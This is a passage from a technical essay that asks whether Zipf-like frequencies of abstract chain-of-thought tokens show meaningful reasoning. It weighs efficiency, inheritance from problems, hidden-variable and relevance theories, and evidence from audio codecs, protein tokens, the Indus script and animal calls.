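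The argument about combinations may be more relevant. A model with only 64 tokens and many concepts to express would have to combine tokens, so by this argument the frequencies of combinations should follow a Zipf-like pattern. But random typing also produces power laws among strings, so the pattern alone would not be enough to show a meaningful language.

### Short words for common meanings

Zipf also described the law of abbreviation, by which more common words tend to be shorter, as "the" is shorter than "refrigerator". Ferrer-i-Cancho (2025), in *On the class of coding optimality of human languages*, reports that researchers have found support for this law in 986 languages. It relates a word's frequency to its length, whereas the law that Ramji and colleagues invoke relates frequency to rank.

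Ferrer-i-Cancho and colleagues explain abbreviation, the tendency of common words to be shorter, as a result of compression. Messages are shortest on average when the most common words have the shortest forms. Combining these optimal lengths with Mandelbrot's maximum-entropy argument also gives Zipf's law for word frequencies.

Real languages fall well short of those lengths. Ferrer-i-Cancho cites an analysis of more than 1,000 languages that put their average efficiency at 30% or 40%, depending on whether the code must remain readable without spaces. His 2025 paper therefore replaces the demand for optimal lengths with a weaker one. It considers codes in which word length is a linear function of two optimal lengths, one based on rank and the other on probability:

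length = a × log(rank) + constant

length = −b × log(probability) + constant

Setting the two right-hand sides equal gives a power law with exponent a/b. The law still holds if words are much longer than necessary, as long as their lengths increase in this way. Catalan, Spanish and English appear to meet the conditions.

Single abstract tokens meet the theorem's conditions only trivially. They all have a length of 1, so both slopes are zero and the exponent is 0/0, which is undefined. The theorem is therefore compatible with any set of token frequencies and doesn't predict a particular one.

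Ferrer-i-Cancho also suggests that if compression under the need to separate words produces Zipf's law, the law should be less likely in systems where separating the units is easy or unimportant. His example is animal calls with silences between them. Abstract tokens are an even clearer case, because the software handles each one as a unit and the model never has to detect where it ends. On this account, a Zipf-like curve for abstract tokens would be surprising and would need another explanation.

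### What networks do when symbols are free

Researchers have tested efficiency directly by letting neural networks invent codes, mostly to study word length. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) trained a speaker network to send messages that let a listener network identify which of 1,000 inputs the speaker had received. Each message could contain up to 30 symbols, including an end marker, and training rewarded the pair when the listener identified the right input. The inputs followed Zipf's law by design, so the most common one made up 13% of cases and was 1,000 times as frequent as the rarest.

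The networks made nearly all messages close to the maximum length and gave the longest to the most common inputs, whereas an efficient speaker would have given those inputs the shortest. With an alphabet of 40 symbols, the average message had 29.4 symbols, compared with 3.7 letters for common English words. Chaabouni and colleagues traced this to the listener. Even before training, its internal states for long messages were further apart, which made those messages easier to distinguish. Training also didn't penalize the speaker for extra symbols. When a length penalty was added, the average fell to 7.2 symbols and more common inputs tended to get shorter messages, as the law of abbreviation predicts.

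*LazImpa* (Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux, 2020) got closer to human efficiency by changing both networks. The "lazy" speaker had a length penalty that grew as the pair became more accurate. The "impatient" listener had to guess the input after every symbol, and its training score averaged all the guesses. The table compares the resulting codes, first counting every input equally and then weighting the inputs by frequency.

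| Code | Average length, unweighted | Average length, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Standard networks | 29.6 | 29.9 |
| LazImpa | 5.5 | 3.8 |
| Words in four human languages | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| Shortest possible code | 3.0 | 2.3 |

Neither change alone produced short messages. An impatient listener produced the law of abbreviation, but messages remained around 20 symbols long. A lazy speaker with an ordinary listener kept sending long messages because the useful symbols came at the end. Shortening the messages therefore lowered accuracy, which switched off the length penalty.

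These experiments can't show that efficiency creates Zipf's law for frequencies. The researchers supplied Zipfian inputs, and in a successful code with one message per input, the messages must have the same frequencies as the inputs. The networks did have to learn how long to make each message.

The symbols inside the messages are a better comparison for abstract tokens. They came from a fixed alphabet, each took the same effort to send, and the untrained speaker used them equally often. After training, Chaabouni and colleagues found that the distribution of symbols was very uneven, more so than that of letters in human languages, even though training had included a bonus for varied output. They counted the message for each input once, so the unequal frequencies of the inputs did not directly weight the result. The speakers also repeated the same symbol far more often than the symbols' overall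 frequencies would predict.

So a network can develop a strong preference among symbols that are equally easy to use, even when nothing rewards that preference. It can still communicate successfully, with at least 99% of inputs identified. An uneven frequency curve is therefore not evidence that a code has failed or that it is efficient.

Much of a long message may be padding. Rita and colleagues replaced symbols one at a time with random ones and checked whether the listener changed its answer. In messages from standard networks, only 11% of the symbols mattered. With LazImpa the figure rose to 60%, and the symbol frequencies came to resemble those of letters in human languages. They call this resemblance unexpected, because equal frequencies would have been more efficient. Even counting only informative symbols, LazImpa's messages were longer than the shortest possible code, and they calculate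 that the uneven use of symbols accounts for most of the difference.

These were small recurrent networks with a simple task, and the listener saw only the message. Large language models that can reread the prompt may behave differently. Still, the same replacement test would be easy to run on abstract traces and would show whether the most common tokens are also the ones that matter.

### What would restore the prediction?

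A pressure for low entropy would make token frequencies uneven, but not necessarily Zipfian. A code with 29 equally common tokens and 35 unused ones has an entropy of 4.86 bits, the same as an exact Zipf distribution over all 64. A model that reduced entropy wherever it could while still distinguishing the problems might therefore stop using part of its codebook instead of following Zipf's law.

Confusion between tokens could also affect which frequencies are most informative. The software passes on each token without error, but the network may have trouble distinguishing tokens with similar embeddings. If it couldn't tell two tokens apart, the most informative code would use the two combined as often as one distinct token. An analyst could measure how easily the network confuses each pair and calculate the most informative frequencies from that. Those frequencies would follow Zipf's law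 only if the confusions happened to have the right pattern.

Unequal costs would restore Mandelbrot's prediction most directly. Suppose developers numbered the tokens from 1 to 64 and subtracted t × ln i from the reward for each use of token i. If training started from equal frequencies, the tokens were equally useful, and β again set the strength of the KL penalty, the simplified model of GRPO would give

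p(i) ∝ i^(−t/β)

When t equals β, the result is Zipf's law with an exponent of 1. This version of the theory also predicts that token 1 will be the most common in every training run, but in the experiments, the top token changed from TOKEN_F to TOKEN_T when Ramji and colleagues skipped the warm-up. Even a perfect match would show only the penalty for using each token, because the formula gives the same curve if no token affects the answer.

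## Could the pattern come from the problems or from hidden structure?

Efficiency gives no reason to expect Zipf's law among tokens that all take the same amount of computation, and training alone produces it only if the tokens' scores differ in the right way. But the unevenness might come from the problems instead of the model. Problems require some reasoning steps far more often than others, and a code with a symbol for each step would have the same frequencies. This is probably closest to what Ramji and colleagues have in mind. Two theories from statistical physics also support a meaningful reading. In one, Zipf's law arises from unobserved factors behind the data, and in the other, it is a sign of an efficient representation.

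### Inheriting frequencies from the problems

Let q(k) be the share of reasoning steps that require operation k, and p(z | k) the probability that the model writes token z for that operation. The token's overall frequency is then

p(z) = Σ q(k) × p(z | k)

where the sum runs over all operations. If every operation has its own token, the tokens have the same frequencies as the operations. A Zipf-like need for operations would then produce a Zipf-like curve without any pressure on the frequencies themselves.

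Subroutine use in computer programs follows a similar pattern. *Software Libraries and Their Reuse* counts references to subroutines in shared libraries on three Unix platforms, and the counts fall roughly as 1/n, where n is the subroutine's rank. It attributes this to programmers reusing library code so that they have less to write. A subroutine is a named, reusable operation, much as an abstract token would be if this explanation were right. Ramji and colleagues also mention reusable subroutines, but only as something a hierarchical codebook might make possible.

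Mathematical writing is a less encouraging precedent. *Discovering Mathematical Objects of Interest* (2020) counts the expressions that occur inside formulas in two large collections, and both sets of frequencies follow a shifted power law:

f(r) ∝ 1 / (r + 15.82)^1.3

Over thousands of ranks this looks like Zipf's law, but the shift flattens the start of the curve. The most common expression is only about 8% more common than the second and 7.6 times as common as the 64th. Under Zipf's law with an exponent of 1, it would be twice as common as the second and 64 times as common as the 64th. The comparison is loose because expressions are not operations, but if 64 tokens had frequencies like these, none would be as dominant as TOKEN_F.

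There are also probably more operations than the 64 tokens, so some operations would have to share a token. Suppose that 1,000 operations follow Zipf's law exactly, and that the model uses a separate token for each of the 63 most common operations and the last token for all the others. That last token would make up 37% of all uses, and the next most common only 13%. TOKEN_F could have become dominant this way, but it would then stand for hundreds of unrelated operations instead of one that is useful in many settings.

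### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, used a similar idea to explain why larger language models predict text better. They suppose that a network's knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta, such as a fact or an algorithm. The network learns the most frequently needed quanta first, and the frequency with which text calls for the quantum at rank k follows a power law:

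p(k) ∝ k^−(α + 1)

A model that has learned the first n quanta still predicts badly where a later one is needed. The combined frequency of the later quanta is roughly proportional to n^−α, so the avoidable part of the prediction error also falls as a power of n.

Michaud and colleagues first showed that this can happen in a task they built for the purpose. They gave a network 100 random bits and a label for one of 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to determine whether a particular set of three bits contained an odd number of ones. The network learned each subtask fairly suddenly, roughly from most to least frequent, while its average error fell smoothly as a power law. But the researchers had chosen Zipf-like frequencies for the subtasks, so the experiment could not show that real problems have them.

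Michaud and colleagues' test on real text is more relevant but much rougher. They took 10,000 tokens that a small language model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped the predictions by the similarity of their gradients. A gradient measures how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, so similar gradients suggest that two predictions depend on the same parts of the network. The model's scaling behaviour implied that group size should fall with rank at a slope of −1.08. They measured a slope of about −1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000, with an estimated uncertainty of at least 0.2. They also got similar-looking curves from a very noisy toy model of the clustering. Within most groups, the predictions were of the same token, so ordinary word frequencies may have influenced the group sizes.

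Work from 2025 and 2026 supports some of the quantization model's other assumptions better than it supports the assumption that skill frequencies are Zipf-like. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reports that networks trained on a similar set of artificial tasks learned each task abruptly. The drop in average error was 22.6 times as broad as the drop for a typical single task, which supports the claim that sudden gains can add up to smooth progress. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) derives a new scaling law from the quantization model but assumes Zipf-like skill frequencies instead of measuring them.

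The model's numerical predictions have had mixed success. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the model accurately predicts the gains from larger networks but usually underestimates those from longer training. It also predicts a scaling exponent of zero for network size if skill frequencies have an exponent of exactly 1, which doesn't match observation. In *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025), Dębowski puts an estimate from text statistics into the formulas of Michaud and colleagues and gets scaling exponents of 0.20 for data and 0.25 for network size. A well-known study of language models measured 0.095 and 0.076. Dębowski adds that the measured values vary widely between studies, so the mismatch is not decisive.

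*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) notes that the quanta researchers recover from a trained network often don't correspond to skills a person could interpret. This problem matters more for abstract tokens. The quantization model also usually treats skills as independent, which leaves open how they combine.

Even if the quantization model is right about what networks learn, a network can use a skill without producing a token for it. The tokens would inherit the skills' frequency pattern only if the model assigned tokens to skills in a fairly stable way. Abstract-CoT's training does not require this, because the hidden states can carry the same information.

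The changes during reinforcement learning are also hard to explain by inheritance alone. The prompts all came from one dataset, Dolci-Think-RL, so the need for each operation should have stayed about the same. Yet TOKEN_F became far more common than the other tokens. The model must have changed what it used TOKEN_F for, or how often it used it for the same thing. The less Zipf-like curve after cold-start training fits more easily with inheritance, since tokens that never came to stand for operations could not inherit the operations' frequencies.

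If the code inherited its frequency pattern from the problems, it would be informative, because its tokens would depend on what the prompt requires. It would also be at least partly decodable, since an observer could in principle compile a dictionary matching tokens to operations. But the tokens would not be causal if they only labeled computations that happen elsewhere in the network, which is possible.

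The code would not have to be compositional either. Dębowski describes an artificial source of text, the Santa Fe process, in which each symbol pairs a number k, drawn at random from a Zipf-like distribution, with the kth bit of a fixed list of coin flips. A repeated number always comes with the same bit, so the symbols give consistent information about the list. They have content and Zipf-like frequencies, but their order is random and none builds on another.

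### How a hidden variable produces Zipf's law

Many data sets depend on a variable that the observer doesn't record. For example, what the eye sees affects how retinal neurons fire. *Zipf's law and criticality in multivariate data without fine-tuning* (Schwab, Nemenman and Mehta, 2013) shows that averaging over such a hidden variable can produce Zipf's law in large systems, even if they would not follow the law with the variable held fixed.

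Their simplest example has 100 spins, each of which points up or down. A hidden variable sets the same probability of pointing up for every spin, and the spins are otherwise independent. If that probability is always one half, all 2¹⁰⁰ patterns are equally likely and the rank-frequency curve is flat.

If the probability now varies from one observation to the next, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, then every number of up spins from 0 to 100 has the same probability, 1/101. (Schwab and colleagues use a bell curve for the hidden variable, but this version is easier to calculate.) The 100 patterns with exactly one up spin share that probability equally, so each is a hundredth as likely as the single pattern with none. The table starts with the most common patterns.

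| Number of up spins | Patterns | Last rank | Probability of each pattern | Last rank × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 100 | 2 | 2 | 0.0099 | 0.0198 |
| 1 or 99 | 200 | 202 | 0.000099 | 0.0200 |
| 2 or 98 | 9,900 | 10,102 | 0.0000020 | 0.0202 |
| 3 or 97 | 323,400 | 333,502 | 0.000000061 | 0.0204 |

Under Zipf's law with an exponent of 1, rank times frequency is constant, and the last column barely changes. It reaches only about 0.12 at the last rank, which is roughly 10³⁰. The curve has steps, as in random typing with equally likely keys. Schwab and colleagues smooth the steps by giving each spin a different sensitivity to the hidden variable. In a simulation with 200 such spins, the slope between ranks 100 and 1,000 was −1.012.

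The hidden variable does not need to be finely tuned to produce a Zipf curve. With 100 spins, Schwab and colleagues got nearly perfect Zipf curves when the variable's standard deviation was either 1 or 100. At 0.1, the variable had little effect, and the patterns were almost equally likely.

However, these are the frequencies of whole patterns. In the example, half of the single spins are up and half are down, so their frequency curve is flat. A spin corresponds to one token, and a pattern to a whole trace. The theory therefore predicts Zipf's law for traces under broad conditions, but it doesn't predict any particular curve for the 64 tokens that Ramji and colleagues counted.

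### Words, neurons and the size of the effect

*Zipf's law arises naturally in structured, high-dimensional data* (Aitchison, Corradi and Latham, 2014) extends the argument and also applies it to single words. It defines an observation's energy as the negative logarithm of its probability, so rare observations have high energy. Zipf's law holds exactly when energies are spread evenly, meaning that a word picked at random from a text is as likely to be very rare as very common.

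In English, the hidden variable could be the part of speech. English has few determiners, such as "the" and "this", and uses them often, while it has many nouns, most of them rare. Aitchison and colleagues found that word frequencies followed Zipf's law when all parts of speech were combined, but not within any single one.

A codebook of 63 tokens could work in the same way. Suppose that reasoning involves six equally common kinds of step, and that the model has one token for the first kind, two for the second, then four, eight, 16 and 32. If it picks at random among the tokens for a given kind, the single token has a share of 16.7%, the next two have 8.3% each, and the last 32 have 0.5% each. The curve is a staircase close to Zipf's law. Each token gives about 2.6 bits of information about the kind of step, and the random choice among interchangeable tokens adds 2.5 bits of noise. The example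 depends on the groups doubling in size, and nothing in Abstract-CoT's training would make them do that.

To measure how much a candidate variable contributes, Aitchison and colleagues calculate the share of the variation in energy that it explains:

variance of the average energy between groups / total variance of the energy

For words grouped by part of speech, the share was 0.58. For the firing patterns of 30 retinal cells responding to flashes of light, grouping by the time since the flash gave a share of 0.67, and grouping by the number of cells that fired gave 0.95. The number of cells that fired is a summary of the pattern itself, so a high share doesn't mean that the variable caused the pattern.

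An analyst could calculate the same share for abstract tokens grouped by the kind of problem, but the tokens could be informative even if the share were low. Suppose four kinds of problem are equally common, each has its own 16 tokens, and the token frequencies follow the same curve within each set. Each token then identifies the kind of problem the model is working on, but the share is zero because the average energy is the same for all four kinds. The curve's shape and the tokens' link to the problems would have separate causes.

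Zipf's law can appear without a hidden variable. Aitchison and colleagues point out that someone could list observations in a random order and assign each a probability inversely proportional to its position. They still conclude that, when Zipf's law appears, "a latent variable model seems likely", because such models produce the law so easily. This inference is reasonable for patterns across many neurons but much weaker for 64 tokens, because random differences between the tokens' scores can produce a similar curve.

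The hidden variable may also be uninteresting. In random typing, it is word length, according to Aitchison and colleagues. In Abstract-CoT, it could be the number of tokens in a trace, in which case the theory would show only that traces vary in length. If the variable were instead a property of the prompt, such as the kind of problem, the code would carry information about the prompt. The theory would still not show that the code is causal or compositional, or that anyone could decode more from it than that one property.

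Most whole traces would occur only once, so testing the theory on them requires a simplification. An analyst could choose 30 tokens, matching the number of retinal cells, and record only which of them appear in each trace. The common patterns would recur often enough to rank. To check whether length explains the curve, the analyst could repeat the count using only traces of the same length.

### Is Zipf's law a sign of an efficient representation?

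In *Statistical Criticality arises in Most Informative Representations* (2019), Cubero, Jo and colleagues argue that power-law frequencies can serve as a "certificate of the efficiency" of a representation. They also argue that Zipf's law marks the best trade-off between two kinds of information.

Resolution is the ordinary entropy of the observed outcomes. Relevance, which Bellina and Servedio also use, counts outcomes that occur equally often as one. If a sample has N observations, k(s) is the number of times outcome s occurs, and m(k) is the number of outcomes that occur k times, then

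resolution = −Σ [k(s)/N] log₂ [k(s)/N]

relevance = −Σ [k m(k)/N] log₂ [k m(k)/N]

For example, suppose four outcomes occur 4, 2, 1 and 1 times. The resolution is 1.75 bits and the relevance is 1.5 bits. The difference of 0.25 bits comes from distinguishing the two outcomes that occur once. Cubero and colleagues regard that part as noise, because the frequencies give no reason to treat those two outcomes differently.

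They then look for the samples with the highest relevance at each level of resolution. When data are scarce compared with the number of possible outcomes, the frequencies in these samples follow power laws:

m(k) ∝ k^−(μ + 1)

Here μ is the number of bits of relevance gained for each bit of resolution given up by describing the data more coarsely. At μ = 1, the sum of resolution and relevance is highest, and the frequencies follow Zipf's law.

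As in Bellina and Servedio's theory, there is no trade-off between resolution and relevance in a large sample of only 64 tokens. Suppose the counts are 1,001, 1,002 and so on up to 1,064. Because the tokens are almost equally common and no two counts match, resolution and relevance are both close to their 6-bit maximum. Their sum is about 12 bits, compared with 9.7 bits for an exact Zipf distribution. For a codebook sampled this well, an almost flat curve therefore scores higher on the criterion than Zipf's law.

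The theory is not meant for such cases. *Quantifying relevance in learning and inference* (Marsili and Roudi, 2022) describes relevance as redundant when data are abundant, and the review leaves out reinforcement learning. The theory fits whole traces better, since there are far more possible traces than anyone could sample.

Even there, a good result would not support any of the four senses of "meaningful" on its own, because resolution and relevance, like the rank-frequency curve, stay the same if an analyst reassigns all the traces to different prompts. Cubero and colleagues define relevance without using what the outcomes represent. They consider this an advantage because it can reveal structure before anyone knows what that structure represents.

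Song, Marsili and Jo (2018), in *Resolution and Relevance Trade-offs in Deep Learning*, tested the theory on neural networks that learned to generate handwritten digits. Their main network had ten hidden layers of on-or-off units, shrinking from 500 units in the first layer to five in the last. They showed it 60,000 images and counted how often each layer entered each state. The state frequencies in the sixth layer came closest to Zipf's law. New digits generated from that layer also best matched the training images in their mix of digits from 0 to 9. The layer had 25 units and therefore over 33 million possible states, so the data were scarce in the way the theory requires.

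The match between Zipf's law and the best layer also held for other narrowing networks and for images of letters. Clustering the digits with a standard method did not produce a power law, so the images alone were not enough to create the pattern.

However, power-law-like frequencies also appeared in shallow networks and in deep networks that did not narrow, although these networks generated digits poorly and their relevance was lower. Some layers had power-law frequencies even before training, when their weights were random. Song and colleagues suggest that training mainly arranges the layers into a hierarchy from fine to coarse descriptions. Their results support using the exponent to compare layers within a suitable network, but a power-law-like curve alone does not show that a network has learned anything.

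### Changing the mix of problems

The easiest way to test whether the pattern comes from the problems is to use the model that Ramji and colleagues have already trained. An analyst would sort prompts by type, generate many traces for each type, and compare the token frequencies. If algebra, geometry and general questions all produced the same frequencies, differences between these types of problem could not explain the curve. The analyst should also compare traces of similar length, in case one type of problem leads to longer traces.

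If token frequencies differ by problem type, changing the mix of prompts will change the overall curve. Suppose TOKEN_F makes up 30% of the tokens for algebra and 10% for geometry, and traces for both are equally long. An even mix gives 20%, and a mix with nine algebra problems for every geometry problem gives 28%. The same averaging would work for any code whose token use depends on the type of problem, so correctly predicting the curve for a new mix would show that the tokens carry information about problem type, but not that they stand for operations.

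A stricter test would predict token frequencies from the operations that problems require. The warm-up data include written chains of thought, so researchers could label the operations in them and estimate how often the model writes each token when a problem requires a given operation. They could then use the formula for inheritance to predict token frequencies on held-out types of problem. Accurate predictions would be good evidence that the tokens are at least partly decodable.

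Schwab and colleagues suggest testing a suspected hidden variable by deliberately changing how much it varies. If problem type is that variable, patterns of tokens should follow Zipf's law less closely when all the prompts are of one type, and more closely again as more varied types are added. If the curve is just as Zipf-like within every type, problem type is not the hidden variable that produces it.

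Retraining would most directly test whether the pattern is inherited from the problems, because experimenters could control how often each operation is needed. They could build problems from 64 known operations, much as Michaud and colleagues built theirs from 500 subtasks, and train three sets of models, using several random seeds for each. The first set would be trained on problems that use all operations equally often, and the second on problems that use them with Zipf-like frequencies. The third would be trained with the same frequencies in reverse order, so that the rarest operation became the most common.

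If token frequencies follow operation frequencies, the curve should be flat in the first set and Zipf-like in the other two, and the most common token should stand for a different operation in the third set than in the second. If all three sets have similar Zipf-like curves, the operation frequencies in the problems are not the cause. The tokens could still stand for operations, because a model might use several tokens for one operation and one token for several others.

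## What has Zipf's law revealed about other codes?

Looking at other codes is an easier check than retraining Abstract-CoT on controlled problems. Researchers have searched for Zipf's law in compressed speech, ancient inscriptions and birdsong, and for some of these codes there is independent evidence of what information the symbols carry.

The useful number is how much more often the pattern appears in meaningful codes than in others. Statisticians call this a likelihood ratio:

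LR = P(pattern | meaningful) / P(pattern | not meaningful)

If the ratio is 1, the pattern is equally common in meaningful and meaningless codes, so finding it in a new code doesn't help show which kind the code is. A study that finds Zipf's law in one more meaningful code adds evidence about how common the pattern is in meaningful codes, but not about how common it is in meaningless ones.

### Speech and image tokens

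A neural audio codec is a network that compresses sound into discrete tokens and decodes them back into sound. As with abstract tokens, the network learns its codebook without anyone assigning meanings to the tokens. But these tokens certainly carry content, since the decoder can rebuild intelligible speech from them.

In *Analysing the Language of Neural Audio Codecs*, Park, Takamichi and colleagues (2025) studied six codecs in 15 configurations, using ten hours each of English and Mandarin speech. They counted strings of two, three, four and six tokens, and the three-token strings came closest to Zipf's law in both languages. Configurations whose three-token strings had more Zipf-like exponents also tended to produce speech that was easier to transcribe and scored higher on an automated measure of naturalness.

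The trend did not hold for pairs or strings of four. Configurations with more codebook levels tended to have better speech and more Zipf-like exponents, so the extra data they store could explain the correlation. A follow-up by Park, Takamichi and colleagues (2026), *Language-Statistical Analysis of Neural Audio Codec Tokens*, describes the earlier correlations as modest, with coefficients below 0.3.

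The follow-up compares 13 codecs, seven of which are in the table. It reports the exponent α of the distribution of counts. This is related to the rank exponent s by α = 1 + 1/s, so Zipf's law (s = 1) corresponds to α = 2. Fit distance is the gap that Clauset and colleagues use to test a power law, and a smaller value means a closer fit. Transcription error measures how much a speech recogniser's transcripts of the original and rebuilt speech differ.

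| Codec | Unit counted | α | Equivalent s | Fit distance | Transcription error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mimi | Pairs | 1.97 | 1.03 | 0.021 | 4% |
| SpeechTokenizer | Triples | 2.01 | 0.99 | 0.014 | 4% |
| EnCodec | Triples | 2.50 | 0.67 | 0.005 | 2% |
| DAC-24k | Triples | 2.72 | 0.58 | 0.010 | 1% |
| BigCodec | Pairs | 2.88 | 0.53 | 0.179 | 6% |
| XCodec2 | Single tokens | 2.96 | 0.51 | 0.050 | 4% |
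| WavTokenizer | Pairs | 4.48 | 0.29 | 0.002 | 21% |

WavTokenizer's pairs fit a power law best, but its exponent is the furthest from Zipf's value of 1 and its speech is the hardest to transcribe. DAC-24k reproduces speech most faithfully, and its exponent is well below 1. The exponents are not strictly comparable, because Park and colleagues used different string lengths for different codecs, but there is no sign here that a good code needs Zipf's exponent.

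The two codecs that come closest to Zipf's exponent, Mimi and SpeechTokenizer, were both trained to capture linguistic content as well as sound, which is the best evidence for a link with language. But S3Tokenizer, which captures only linguistic content, has an α of 2.41, close to the 2.36 of AudioDec, an ordinary codec.

The curve that Ramji and colleagues plotted should be compared with the frequencies of single tokens, which most of these codecs use fairly evenly. The codebook level of SpeechTokenizer that the study analysed has 1,024 tokens, so its entropy could be at most 10 bits per token. The measured entropy is 9.3 bits, whereas exact Zipf frequencies would give about 7.5. The same recordings produce a fairly flat curve for single tokens and a Zipf-like one for triples.

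The exponent α also depends very little on which speech the codec encodes. Park and colleagues used recordings of one English speaker, of many speakers, and of one person speaking Japanese, Korean and English. The choice of recordings accounted for 0.3% of the variation in α, compared with 13% for the type of codec and 28% for background noise.

Noise could even make the curve more Zipf-like. Adding white noise as loud as the speech changed most of the tokens. For codecs with several codebook levels, it lowered α by 0.36 on average, from about 2.39 to about 2.03. Judged by the exponent alone, these codecs' output was more like language with the noise than without it.

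Park and colleagues use "language-like" loosely. A codec qualifies if a power law fits well and new strings appear more slowly as the sample grows. All 13 codecs qualify on clean speech, so the test can't separate better codecs from worse ones. Park and colleagues now advise against treating natural language's exponent as a target for every design.

In *Analyzing the Language of Visual Tokens* (2024), Chan and colleagues found Zipf-like frequencies in the tokens of image-compression networks. Park and colleagues report that performance on later tasks was better when token frequencies were closer to Zipf's law. But Chan and colleagues concluded that image tokens lack the cohesive grammar of natural language. If so, these tokens are informative and Zipf-like without being compositional in the way sentences are.

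Even for ordinary text, a Zipf-like curve is a poor guide to how well a language model will perform. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) compares ways of cutting text into tokens, and closeness to Zipf's law is one of the features it finds unreliable as a predictor.

### An informative code with a nearly flat curve

Proteins constantly change shape, and how they move affects what they do. In *ENSEMBITS*, Shi and Oliver (2026) used simulations of moving proteins to train a network to describe the movement around each amino acid with a single token from a codebook of 2,048.

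It used 99.76% of the codebook, or all but about five tokens. The most common token was only about 4.8 times as frequent as the average one, compared with about 250 times under exact Zipf frequencies.

The tokens are still informative. Shi and Oliver used them to predict how flexible each part of a protein would be, testing on proteins the predictor had not been trained on. The rank correlation between predicted and actual flexibility was 0.71 on one data set, where 1 would be a perfect ordering, and ranged from 0.52 to 0.65 on three others. The tokens explained 31% of the variation in a measure of motion, compared with 10% for the best rival method. Individual tokens can also be partly decoded. Shi and Oliver overlaid examples from different proteins to show that token 162 marks a rigid arrangement and token 18 a flexible one.

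The results on protein function were less clear, and other tokenizers did better on several tasks. These results limit how useful the code is, but they don't undermine the evidence that it describes motion.

The flat curve comes partly from how the network was trained. Its codes started out spread across the data, and the training procedure revived any that fell out of use. Abstract-CoT doesn't revive unused tokens, so its curve could be steeper even if its tokens carried no more information than these codes.

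*Linguistic Laws Meet Protein Sequences* (2024) applies three standard text tokenizers to protein sequences and shows how much the choice of units affects the Zipf slope. One tokenizer gave an average slope of about −1.15, another approached −1 as its vocabulary grew, and the third started near −0.6. The proteins were the same each time, so the differences come from how the tokenizers split the sequences.

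### The Indus inscriptions

No one can directly check the content of undeciphered inscriptions. The Indus civilisation of South Asia, which flourished over 4,000 years ago, left thousands of inscriptions on seals and other objects, typically about five signs long. In 2004 Steve Farmer, Richard Sproat and Michael Witzel argued that the signs were not writing and might instead be religious or political emblems.

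Rajesh Rao and colleagues replied in *Entropic Evidence for Linguistic Structure in the Indus Script* (2009). They mainly tested conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the next sign when the current one is known, rather than Zipf's law. The conditional entropy of the Indus signs fell within the range of several written languages. The signs were more predictable than a random sequence and less predictable than a rigidly ordered one. In 2010, members of the same group fitted a generalised form of Zipf's law to the sign frequencies.

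Sproat objected that the random and rigid sequences were artificial extremes, and that almost any real symbol system would fall between them. A sequence with no rules about order can also have the same conditional entropy as a language. If each sign is drawn independently, knowing the current sign doesn't help to predict the next, so the conditional entropy equals the ordinary entropy. Making some signs more common than others can then lower both to the value found in a language.

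Rao and colleagues replied that they had never offered the measure as proof, but as one piece of evidence that made writing more probable when combined with others, such as the signs' regular positions in the inscriptions. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the likelihood ratio, which requires knowing how real non-linguistic symbols behave.

Sproat's *A Statistical Comparison of Written Language and Nonlinguistic Symbol Systems* (2014) compares more writing systems and more non-linguistic symbol systems than the earlier studies did. None of the previously published methods usefully separated the two kinds. Two measures did, a new one based on repetition and an earlier one with a different cut-off. Both grouped the Indus signs with the non-linguistic systems. Rao and several colleagues disputed this analysis too, and the script remains undeciphered.

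### Animal calls

In 1999 Brenda McCowan and colleagues reported that the frequencies of bottlenose dolphin whistles had a slope close to −1. They and others take this slope as a sign that a repertoire balances variety and repetition well, and so could carry a lot of information. *The use of Zipf's law in animal communication analysis* (Suzuki, Buck and Tyack, 2005) argued that the slope can't show this, because processes without linguistic structure can produce it too. *The appropriate use of Zipf's law in animal communication studies* (McCowan, Doyle and colleagues, 2005) defended the slope as a first step for comparing repertoires, to be followed by measures of how calls depend on one another.

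A study of mice supports the objection. In *Development of Social Vocalizations in Mice*, Grimsley, Monaghan and Wenstrup (2011) sorted 28,384 calls into 11 types and calculated the Zipf slope at each age. It was −1.97 at five days old, about −1.03 at 13 days and −1.48 in adults. By this measure, the 13-day-old pups, which had been able to hear for only about three days, had a better-balanced repertoire than adults. But the order of the calls had more structure in adults than in pups of any age.

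With only 11 types, a few rare calls can also shift the slope a lot. *Shannon entropy as a robust estimator of Zipf's Law* warns that different methods of estimating the exponent can give misleading results for real animal calls, and recommends calculating it from entropy instead.

Some meaningful calls don't follow the law. *Brevity is not a universal in animal communication* (Clink, Ahmad and Klinck, 2020) reviews earlier work and reports that the calls of Carolina chickadees follow Zipf's law but those of black-capped chickadees do not. Yet Templeton and colleagues (2005) showed that black-capped chickadees add more "dee" notes to their alarm calls when a predator is more dangerous, and other chickadees respond to the difference.

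### Songs without words

House finch song gives one of the best reported fits. Youngblood (2024), in *Language-like efficiency and structure in house finch song*, analysed 2,724 songs from 331 birds in the New York area. A computer sorted the syllables into types at three levels of detail, because there is no agreed list of finch syllables. Youngblood then fitted both Zipf's law and Mandelbrot's version of it, a shifted power law like the one for mathematical expressions:

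f(r) = c / (r + β)^α

Here α is the rank exponent and β is the shift. The table shows R², the share of the variation in frequency that each curve explains.

| Syllable types | Zipf's law | Mandelbrot's version |
|---|---|---|
| 114 | 0.945 | 0.995 |
| 596 | 0.777 | 0.995 |
| 1,646 | 0.523 | 0.995 |

Youngblood counts a fit above 0.8 as consistent with the law, because human languages fall in that range. Mandelbrot's version of the law meets that threshold at every level of grouping, while Zipf's original meets it only when the computer groups the syllables into a few broad types.

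The curve that fits with an R² of 0.995 is quite different from the usual Zipf curve. With 596 types and fitted values of α = 1.20 and β = 5.69, the most common syllable is only about 18% more common than the second, instead of twice as common. The R² threshold of 0.8 is also easy to pass, since Mandelbrot's formula fits the expected lengths of the pieces of a stick broken at 63 random points with an R² above 0.95.

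Youngblood interprets the results as evidence that a need for efficiency has shaped the song. He doesn't claim that the syllables have meanings, and notes that explanations of Zipf's law in which signals stand for objects or concepts don't apply to birdsong.

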